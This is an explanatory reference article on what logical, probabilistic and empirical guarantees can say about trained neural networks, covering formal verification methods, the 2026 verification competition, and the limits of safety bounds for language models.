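# Logical, probabilistic and empirical guarantees about the behaviour of trained neural networks

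## What "must" can mean for a trained model

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights automatically, changing them a little at a time until the function's outputs come close to those in a collection of examples. Neural networks write text and code, steer robots and read medical scans, and the people who rely on them want to know how they will behave on untried inputs. The answers often contain strong words: the model *must* refuse a certain kind of request, *cannot* exceed the safe dose, or will *always* stop at a red light.

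A claim that a trained model "must" behave in some way can rest on very different kinds of support. A logical guarantee follows by deduction from stated premises and has no exceptions while they hold. A probabilistic guarantee is a proved bound on how often something happens, or on how often the procedure that gives the bound is wrong. Empirical evidence comes from observed cases and leaves unobserved cases open. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, draws similar distinctions. Formal verification, which proves that a system meets a stated requirement, can cover the worst case but scales badly. Statistical methods suit complex systems better but may miss rare events. Testing gives no formal guarantee, though the workshop participants still thought it crucial where failures are severe.

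### Networks, training and sampling

A neural network is a function f(x; w), where x is the input and w the weights. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's units, fixes the general form of f, and w determines the rest. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) presents a small example, a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when its concentration in the blood is too high. The input is five numbers (drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), which pass through a layer of 128 units and another of 64 to produce a single number, the dose. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset, and replaces a negative result with zero. Including the offsets, w contains 9,089 numbers. After training, f is deterministic, so the same five readings always give the same dose.

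Training does involve chance. Sirman and colleagues simulated 50 patients for 24 days under a rule-based dosing scheme, recorded each patient's state and dose every 12 hours, and adjusted w to reduce the average squared difference between the network's doses and the recorded ones. Training runs usually start from random weights and take the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. A different seed, or a different 50 patients, would have produced different weights.

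A language model is a network whose input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and whose output is a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p(t) = exp(z_t / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, and a low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. A program then picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating until it reaches an end marker or a maximum length. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes this loop. The program always picks the most probable token under greedy decoding, and otherwise draws one at random.

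The formula gives every token some chance of coming next at any temperature above zero, because an exponential is always greater than zero. In exact arithmetic, a language model under plain sampling can therefore produce any string of tokens up to the maximum length. A model literally "cannot" produce a token when the decoding program excludes it from the draw. Top-p sampling excludes the improbable tail, and grammar-constrained decoding excludes tokens that would break a required format.

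### Kinds of necessity

Philosophers have long distinguished the meanings of words like "must" and "cannot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences that each rule something out but are true for very different reasons. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of the laws of nature. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. You cannot castle in chess while your king is in check, because the rules forbid it. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence rules him out.

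In claims about networks, "must" can express different kinds of necessity. It is logically necessary that a network whose last unit replaces negative numbers with zero has no negative outputs, since denying this leads to a contradiction. It is physically necessary that a signal takes some time to cross a chip. Most guarantees about networks express a weaker kind, conditional necessity, in which the behaviour follows from premises that could have been false.

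On the encyclopedia's definition, a claim is epistemically necessary for someone only if that person's evidence, together with ideal reasoning, rules out its negation. A high probability, even 99.99%, does not rule it out. People still say "it must be safe by now" after a long run of good results, much as they say that Fred must have stolen the book, even when those results only make safety highly probable.

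"Must" can also express a requirement. A company's policy may include the sentence "The model must refuse requests for nerve agents", which remains in force even if the model complies with such a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a kind of necessity alethic when being necessary entails being true. Logical and physical necessity are alethic, but legal necessity is not, because people can commit murder even though the law requires that nobody does. A specification, a precise statement of the required behaviour and the inputs for which it is required, is by itself only a requirement of this kind, and proving that a network meets it is a separate task.

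Conditional necessity also does not guarantee that the behaviour will occur, because a premise may be false while the "if … then" statement remains true. For example, a proof about a dosing network can be correct even though it assumes a wrong model of the human body.

### The scope of "necessarily"

A common mistake is to move the word "necessarily" from a whole conditional onto its second half. Swartz (1993) gives an example in *'The' Modal Fallacy*. If Paul is the father of two boys and a girl, he must have a son. Paul is the father of two boys and a girl, so he has a son, but not necessarily, because he could have had no children. With □ for "necessarily", the premises □(H → S) and H entail S but not □S.

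For networks, the argument has two premises. Necessarily, a network with this architecture and these weights does B, and the trained model has this architecture and these weights. The conclusion is that the trained model necessarily does B, but the premises show only that it does B. That is useful, and may be all that matters to someone who will only ever run this one set of weights. The mistake causes problems when people also apply "necessarily" to next month's retrained version, or to "models trained this way".

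When "the model" names the function with exactly these 9,089 numbers, its behaviour is a matter of mathematics, and mathematical truths are necessary if anything is. More often, people use the phrase to describe whatever came out of the training run or whatever the hospital has installed, and that could have been a different function.

Models trained from different seeds may be broadly similar. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs of language models in five sizes, with several runs at each size differing only in the seed. The course of training was highly consistent apart from some outlier runs. Finer behaviour varies more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models from different seeds. The probabilities converged early in training and then diverged. Larger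 models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did.

A model's safety behaviour can vary with the random seed used in training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small language models further on harmless data, five times each, changing only the seed, and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled a 0.73 share of the requests with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Training a model on its own answers did much less damage to safety than training it on human-written answers to the same questions. Equal test scores don't rule out such differences, because models with similar validation accuracy can still differ substantially on other kinds of data. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines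 this problem, known as underspecification, in medical imaging.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use a form of proof that keeps the necessity in its place. It has two parts:

ψ(N) and, for every f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Here N is the trained network, S the ordinary software around it, W a model of the physical world, Φ the safety property of the whole system, and ψ a requirement on the network alone. In the example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. Under those premises, the car never leaves the road if its controller meets ψ. This requires that whenever the current and previous sensor readings, a and b, both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the controller's output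 plus 2a − b lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The general theorem holds for every function f, including networks not yet trained. The fact that this particular network meets ψ has to be established separately, and again after retraining.

### One case and every case

"Some input makes the network exceed the limit" is an existence claim, so one such input proves it. The same input refutes the universal claim that no input makes the network exceed the limit. An input that breaks a specification is called a counterexample. Sirman and colleagues trained their network to prove the existence claim that training can produce a network with the required safety property. They did not try to make it perform well.

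Universal claims are harder to support. Checking every case would prove one, but this is rarely feasible. If each of the five readings is a 32-bit number, the dosing network has up to 2^160 possible inputs, more than 10^48. Testing 3,000 of them, or even 3 billion, leaves nearly all of them untested. A proof can cover all the inputs in a range at once, although no method can settle every question of this kind for programs in general.

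People still learn from incomplete lists. The question of what justifies this is the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in 1739. For example, people infer that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing because all the bread observed so far has been. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's argument, this inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish that assumption, because nature could change course without contradiction, and any argument from past experience would be circular, since it already relies on the assumption. Philosophers still disagree about whether the problem has a solution.

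A network with fixed weights will compute the same function f tomorrow as it does today, which removes part of the worry. We still do not know the value of f at inputs we have not tested, or which inputs the network will receive tomorrow.

### Three sources of probability

Statistics replaces Hume's vague assumption of resemblance with the definite assumption that the test cases and the future cases come from the same input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs arise. "The dose is right for 99.9% of patients" has no meaning until someone specifies which patients, because the figure for the same network will differ between a children's ward and a geriatric ward. *Science of Safe AI* warns that assumptions about input distributions may fail in practice and that the methods are brittle when the distribution shifts.

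Sampling adds another source of randomness in language models, even when the prompt is fixed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, each at four temperatures with five seeds. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. Even at temperature 0, where greedy decoding should remove chance, it changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this to small variations in how graphics processors do arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling, so the figures somewhat overstate how often the models' behaviour changed. Still, a single refusal is not enough to establish that a model consistently refuses a prompt.

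A confidence level describes the statistical procedure, not the inputs or the model. Over many repetitions, a method with a 95% confidence level gives a correct bound at least 95% of the time. One sentence can contain all three probabilities, for example "with 95% confidence, for at least 99.9% of prompts, the model refuses with probability at least 0.99".

Most of the calculations behind such sentences require independent sampling. Draws are independent when the outcome of one carries no information about the others, and the probability that several outcomes all occur is then the product of their separate probabilities. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.99 on each independent try, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%. Samples can easily fail to be independent. The 50 simulated patients of Sirman and colleagues yield some 2,400 records,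 but a patient's state at noon is a good predictor of the same patient's state at midnight, so for many purposes the effective sample size is closer to 50 than to 2,400.

### One claim, five readings

Take a network like theirs for some imaginary drug, and the claim "this dosing network never recommends more than 10 mg".

If the claim covers every input, it means f(x; w) ≤ 10 for all x, including impossible inputs such as a patient temperature of 4,000 °C. This is false for most networks built from such units, because the output keeps growing as the input moves further in some direction. An engineer can make it true by adding a last step that replaces anything above 10 with 10. The claim then holds for every possible w, so no seed or dataset could have made it false, and "any network of this design must stay below the limit" is correct. The network of Sirman and colleagues has one property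 of this sort. Its last unit turns negative numbers into zero, so the dose is never negative, however the network is trained.

More often the claim concerns a stated range. Sirman and colleagues specify ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kg, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, and similar limits for the white cell count and the drug concentration. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification or to find a counterexample, can check "f(x; w) ≤ 10 for every x in this range". A proof would cover every input in the range but none outside it. The simulated patients in their training data were up to 90 years old, one year beyond the range of the specification.

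A guarantee "for 99.9% of inputs" depends on an input distribution and allows exceptions. In a hospital with 500 patients on two doses a day, one exception in a thousand means about one excessive dose every day. The figure also does not carry over to an individual patient. Swartz illustrates this with invented recovery rates for pneumonia: 98% of all patients, 23% of those in their eighties and 11% of those with congestive heart failure. Somebody can belong to all three groups, so none of these rates is simply that person's probability of recovery. Similarly, the excessive doses could all go to the patients with the weakest kidneys.

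"In 3,000 tests" means only that the network output no dose above 10 mg on the 3,000 inputs tested. If those inputs were drawn independently from the distribution met in use, the result also supports a bound on the failure rate, since a network that fails once in a thousand inputs would pass all 3,000 tests only about one time in twenty. The bound has no basis if someone picked the inputs by hand.

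The claim "in use" is the one that matters to the patient, and it needs the most premises. The sensors have to be right, nobody may have swapped the weights, and the computer has to carry out the function f correctly. Even then, a limit on each dose does not limit the amount of drug in the blood, because doses add up. Sirman and colleagues therefore proved something about the blood level itself. They require the network to keep the current level plus the peak effect of the new dose within the safe limit. If the next dose comes only after the previous one has peaked, the older doses can only be wearing off, so the total stays within the limit after any number of doses. This follows by mathematical induction, which is a form of deduction. The conclusion depends on a simplified model of the body as a single well-mixed container, and on the verifier's result, which the proof software accepts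 as an axiom without checking it. It also covers only overdose, so a network that gave every patient almost no drug would satisfy the same theorem and leave the infection untreated.

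## Proofs about one trained network

A verifier treats a trained network as a fixed formula made of additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear steps, and analyses that formula instead of testing inputs one at a time. A query consists of the network with its weights, a region of inputs, and a condition that the output must meet throughout the region. The verifier returns a proof that the condition holds, a counterexample that anyone can confirm by running the network on it, or no answer if it runs out of time or memory.

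Many of the queries that researchers study concern local robustness. Take an image a to which a classifier gives the label c, and let every pixel value change by at most ε. The classifier is locally robust at a if no such change alters the label:

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every other label j, whenever |x_i − a_i| ≤ ε for every i

Here f_j(x) is the network's score for label j. Local robustness is popular partly because researchers can state it without defining a stop sign in terms of pixels. But a locally robust network can still be wrong. If it labels a stop sign as a speed limit, a proof of robustness shows that it mislabels all the nearby images too.

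### A network with two units

Most of the networks in this field replace negative values by zero, as the vancomycin network does. The operation is called ReLU, with ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Two such units are enough to show how a proof works. Let x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 + h2

The claim is that y ≤ 1.5 for every input in this square.

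The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, layer by layer. Since x1 and x2 lie in [0, 1], x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], and so does x1 + x2 − 1. After ReLU, h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2]. This is correct but doesn't prove the claim. h1 equals 1 only when x2 = 0, and h2 equals 1 only when x2 = 1, so no input can make both equal 1. The calculation includes that case because it bounds each unit separately and ignores that both depend on the same x2.

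A bound like this is an over-approximation, meaning that it covers every output the network can give and some that it can't. The method is sound because if all the covered outputs meet the condition, the real ones do too. It is not complete, because the only covered outputs that break the condition may be ones the network can't give. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call such cases false alarms. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls them "stupid mistakes" but says the approach works well in practice.

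We can get an exact answer by splitting the square into parts according to whether each unit is on (its input is positive) or off (its output is zero). Within each part, y is a linear function.

| First unit | Second unit | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x1 − 1 | 1 |
| on | off | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The four parts cover the whole square, so y never exceeds 1, and the claim y ≤ 1.5 is true. No smaller bound holds, because y = 1 at the input (1, 0).

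The same procedure is infeasible for larger networks if it has to check every case. A network with 300 units has 2^300 on/off patterns, about 10^90. Many of these patterns match no input, but a verifier still must avoid checking them one by one.

### Linear bounds and branching

Linear bound propagation keeps part of the information that intervals lose. It replaces each ReLU by two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

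αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the example, both units have l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. This gives h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 0.5 ≤ 1.5, which proves the claim without any splitting.

It would not prove the stricter claim y ≤ 1.2, which is also true. For this we need branch and bound, which splits a problem only where the bounds are too loose. Suppose we split on the first unit. When it is off, y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 ≤ 1, which proves the claim for that half. When it is on, the bound is still 1.5, so we split again on the second unit and find y ≤ 1 whether that unit is on or off. The proof needs three cases instead of four. In a large network this can avoid an enormous number of cases, because one tight enough bound can prove the claim for every on/off pattern below a branch.

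A verifier can also split the input region. If we cut the square at x1 = 0.5, plain intervals give y ≤ 1 on the left half. Cutting the right half at x2 = 0.5 gives y ≤ 1.5 on both pieces, which proves the original claim again. Splitting works well for networks with a handful of inputs but badly for images, which have thousands of inputs to split.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors and automatically adjusts the bounds' slopes, α, to tighten them. Memory is one practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations must hold the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single processor. They adapted techniques from training large models to spread the load over several processors.

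How hard a property is to prove depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units whose on/off state is uncertain. The same properties hold for the rewritten network, but they are harder to prove with a verifier.

### Reluplex and the limits of exact verification

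An older approach treats the query as a set of constraints to solve. Guy Katz and colleagues published the best-known early example, Reluplex, in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLU. The solver looks for a counterexample by assigning a value to every quantity in the network. At first it lets some units violate h = ReLU(z), then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit too often. If every case is contradictory, no counterexample exists.

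Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties they tested limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower. This property is much broader than local robustness because it covers a whole class of encounters.

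The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gave verifiers 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three verifiers settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

Progress of this kind has a theoretical limit. Katz and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether some input in the region breaks the property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if there is a quick way to check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. No known method is fast on all cases of an NP-complete problem.

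Checking is quick because fixing the right on/off state for every unit makes the whole network linear, and linear programming can then find the counterexample.

To show that verification is NP-hard, it's enough to encode a known NP-complete problem as a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose which variables are true so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Adding one such unit per clause gives an output that is zero only if all the clauses hold. The network's inputs can also be fractions, but x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so a second output can rule the fractions out. An input that makes both outputs zero is then a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists would therefore solve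 3-SAT quickly.

The theorem is about the worst case, so a particular query may be easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers settled all of them.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, on common hardware and with a time limit for each query. The 2025 edition ranked seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 edition ranked thirteen. The 2026 main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, no answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16.

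These are some of the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the main track:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Share settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without branching. It refuted nearly as many properties as the leaders but proved barely a quarter as many, so most of the proofs needed more than one pass of bounds. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

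The winner left 209 queries without a correct answer, and 77 of those concerned two vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as language models. These two have only two and three layers, with about 70,000 weights each, and label about 60% of test images correctly. The queries allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The range of permitted inputs matters as much here as the size of the network, since some of the VGG16 queries allow changes to all 150,528 input values and others to only a single pixel.

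These percentages are not success rates for neural networks in general. Several benchmarks leave out queries that a simple method could already prove, which makes the competition harder than a random selection of queries would be. But their proposers also had to choose networks that at least some tools could handle.

Wrong answers matter more than their number suggests, because a verifier is useful only if people can trust the proofs it reports. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one. The total includes both false verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples, and the largest count by far, 955 for a new tool called Agate, came from a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. SobolBox, by contrast, samples the network's outputs, searches for extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, a method its author describes as unsound.

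False proofs are also hard to catch. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can show that a tool's proof is false only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be right, but the proposers had filtered out most of the queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. Two other benchmarks address this weakness. One contains counterexamples hidden by its designers, and the other uses the 3-SAT puzzles, whose answers are known in advance. A more thorough remedy would be to make every tool output a proof that a small independent program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

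### Language models

These methods are difficult to apply to language models because the models are large and their input is a sequence of words, which has no obvious equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Researchers usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and let those numbers vary a little.

Unlike ReLU networks, transformers also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. This happens in their attention layers, which determine how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. To bound the product qk from above with a linear function, a verifier needs a flat surface that lies above the curved surface qk. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then q and k are each valid upper bounds on qk, and so is any weighted average of the two. Earlier verifiers always used the same bound. Liu and colleagues choose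 the weighting separately for each product and optimise it until the proof succeeds or time runs out. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also blend such bounds in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, and verify many queries that earlier methods could not.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on ten small transformers, with one to six layers, that judge whether a review is positive or negative. In each query, the embedding of one word could vary while the rest of the sentence stayed fixed. For the six-layer models, the largest region they could verify was up to 3.6 times as large as with the earlier method. These are complete proofs about whole transformers, but none of the models generates text.

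The competition's own language benchmark covers only small networks, with one hidden layer of 128 units. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proofs don't cover that model. The benchmark's 1,080 queries concern questions such as whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. The top two tools settled them all, proving 418 and refuting 662.

The most ambitious attempt to verify a model that generates text is *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which reports the first end-to-end verification of the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), with 124 million weights. It aims to show that the prediction stays the same when all the token embeddings in a short text vary slightly at once. The method approximates the stack of layers by a linear function around the original input and adds an allowance for the approximation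 error.

By the paper's own calibration, the typical variation of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The region therefore contains no other real text, so the result doesn't cover even a single changed word. The end-to-end results also fall short of a logical guarantee, as this reference uses the term, because the error allowance is estimated rather than proven. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that gives a proven upper limit on the error, but in the reported runs they estimate the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2. They call all their certificates sound, and a search for counterexamples in 450 trials found none.

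Their results for GPT-2's first layer don't have this gap. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (parallel components of an attention layer) that both seemed to attend to an earlier occurrence of a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues checked 60 sentences, letting the embeddings vary by up to 0.0005. They proved that one head's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. When the embeddings could vary by up to 0.002, the proofs failed for both heads.

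The regions are tiny partly because broader properties are often false. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced a single word with a synonym in texts given to GPT-2, and its prediction of the next token changed 21% of the time, so no verifier can prove the model robust to synonyms. They verify only how closely a simplified stand-in for one layer matches the original, and they write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) apply verification under synonym changes to fairness.

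Long texts are also harder to verify, because over-approximation accumulates with every step. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) includes a small test on two models that predict text one character at a time. The verifiers computed how far one character's embedding could move with a guarantee that a prediction 1,024 characters later would stay the same. The certified distances were between 0.024 and 0.080. For one of the models, a direct search for counterexamples found none within a distance of 10, even when the altered character was only eight places back. A failed search doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples, so the true limit could be anywhere in that gap.

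#### Proofs about the probability of a response

Another line of work fixes the input and examines the outputs. The strongest results for models of a useful size come from *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). Given one prompt and one automatic check, such as whether a toxicity classifier scores the response below 0.5, *BEAVER* bounds the probability that the model's response passes.

BEAVER explores the tree of possible responses, in which each branch is a token with a probability given by the model. At every step, the program extends the most probable unfinished response and applies the check to each completed one. Suppose the responses that passed have a total probability of 0.70, those that failed have 0.20, and the unexplored branches have the remaining 0.10. Then the probability of passing must lie between 0.70 and 0.80. The bounds are valid whenever the program stops. The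 guarantee is probabilistic, but its bounds follow by deduction, without sampling, so they have no confidence level.

Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using 300 adversarial prompts per task. They counted a prompt as safe if the model's response has at least a 90% chance of passing the check, and as risky if the chance is lower. On toxicity, the bounds showed Llama-3.3-70B to be risky on 279 prompts and safe on one, with 20 undecided. Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142. Each prompt took about two minutes.

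*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also proves lower bounds on the probability of harmful output. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower bound can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe.

These guarantees cover large models, but each holds for only one exact prompt, so changing even a comma would require a new run. The responses were at most 32 tokens long, roughly a sentence or two, and the number of branches grows quickly with length. A prompt can be judged "safe" even if one response in ten fails the check.

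### What a finished proof makes necessary

A finished proof shows that a property must hold given these weights, this input region and the arithmetic that the proof assumes. Small changes to these premises can make the property false. For example, the claim y ≤ 1.5 about the network with two units fails if retraining changes one weight so that h1 = ReLU(1.6x1 − x2), because the input (1, 0) then gives y = 1.6. It also fails if the weights stay the same but x1 may go up to 2, because the input (2, 0) gives y = 3. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round their results.

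Our confidence in the statement also depends on the verifier, because a bug in the program can lead us to believe a false property. The competition shows that this is a practical concern.

Most proved properties are narrow, partly because wider ones take more computation. In a wider region of inputs, more units could be either on or off, which loosens the bounds and multiplies the cases to check. Special training makes networks easier to verify but doesn't remove the problem. One such network in the 2026 benchmarks labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% of the images that the label is correct and stays so when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the inputs, can handle larger networks but gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

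Some broad properties are also impossible. If a classifier's scores vary continuously and it uses more than one label, there must be a boundary between the labels, and inputs close to it can't be robust. So no classifier of interest is robust at every input. Definitions of global robustness, the subject of *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), have to allow for this.

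The main obstacle, though, is often the specification. Pixel boxes are easy to define, but they are a poor substitute for the changes people care about, such as fog or a different camera angle. The competition's benchmark on camera movement yielded 93 proofs from 100 queries, but for movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Broad proofs are possible when there are few inputs and each has a physical meaning, as with ACAS Xu. In another benchmark, the controllers have two to six inputs and the queries cover every state within fixed limits. The leading tools proved six of the twelve queries and refuted the other six. There is no comparable formula for text. Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their toxicity proofs are about the scores of a particular classifier, which is itself a neural network.

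## Theorems about every model of a kind

Engineers have to redo a proof about a trained network whenever training changes its weights. Some claims about a network f(x; w) hold for every setting of the weights w, so their proofs still apply after further training. A few guarantee something useful about a design. The better-known ones are impossibility theorems, which people cite when they say that language models must make things up or that nobody could ever verify them.

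### Guarantees by construction

The 10 mg cap on the dosing network is a guarantee of this kind, because training can change the network's output before the cap is applied but not the cap itself.

A similar argument covers monotonicity, for example a requirement that the dose never falls as the white blood cell count rises. Suppose all the network's weights are positive and every unit applies a function that never decreases, such as ReLU. Raising an input then cannot lower the output of any unit in the first layer, so it cannot lower any in the second layer, and so on up to the network's output. Ordinary training could make a weight negative, so the engineer writes each weight as e^v, which is always positive, and trains v instead.

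Other designs build in a symmetry. A network that reads a list of a patient's medicines can compute numbers g(m; w) for each medicine m, add these up across the list, and pass only the sum to later layers. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the order of the list affects the output only through rounding errors. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, also build in knowledge about invariance, as Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues note in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026).

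The counterpart for language models is masking. Before the softmax, the decoding program sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a forbidden token has zero probability of coming next, whatever score the network gave it. Chiatti and colleagues mention systems that use masking to keep a model's output within a grammar.

These guarantees need little computation and have no exceptions, but they cover little of what people want from a model. A network that gives every patient 10 mg can satisfy both a dose cap and a monotonicity requirement while ignoring what each patient needs. A grammar can force a model to fill in a valid prescription form, but it doesn't ensure that the dose is correct. Even the form is guaranteed to be valid only if a length limit doesn't cut it off. Masking the token for a dangerous chemical doesn't stop the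 model from spelling the name with smaller tokens or describing the substance in other words. The method works for requirements that a short rule can express in terms of numbers or tokens, and nobody has such a rule for whether an output is harmful.

### What softmax leaves possible

Without a mask, the architecture of a language model guarantees almost the opposite. Softmax gives every token some chance of coming next, so no training can make a string within the maximum length impossible under ordinary sampling in exact arithmetic. The chance also has a lower limit. Let the vocabulary contain K tokens, and let R be the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Every term in the softmax sum is at most the exponential of the highest score over T, so for every token t

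p(t) ≥ e^(−R/T) / K

"Possible" means very little here. With 100,000 tokens, a gap of 30 and a temperature of 1, the formula guarantees each token a probability of about 10^−18, and a particular string of 20 tokens about 10^−360. In this sense, a model trained only on cake recipes could produce instructions for a nerve agent, and so could a program that picks tokens at random. The result applies equally to safe and dangerous models, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

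Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, describe much of safety training as reweighting, which multiplies the probabilities of some outputs by small factors and of others by large ones. These factors are all positive, so reweighting can make a possible output much rarer but cannot make it impossible.

Truncated sampling, such as greedy decoding or top-p sampling, makes some strings impossible. But these methods remove tokens based on their scores, which depend on the weights and the prompt. A token removed after one prompt may be the most likely after another. Unlike a mask with a fixed list, truncation therefore doesn't exclude any particular string for every model.

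Finite precision has a similar effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^x rounds to zero when x is below about −104, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, a gap of about 10.4 is enough. In 16-bit half precision, the limit for x is about −17. Rounding may therefore prevent a real program from producing some strings that the formula allows, but this effect was not designed for safety.

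### Prompts that bring out unlikely behaviour

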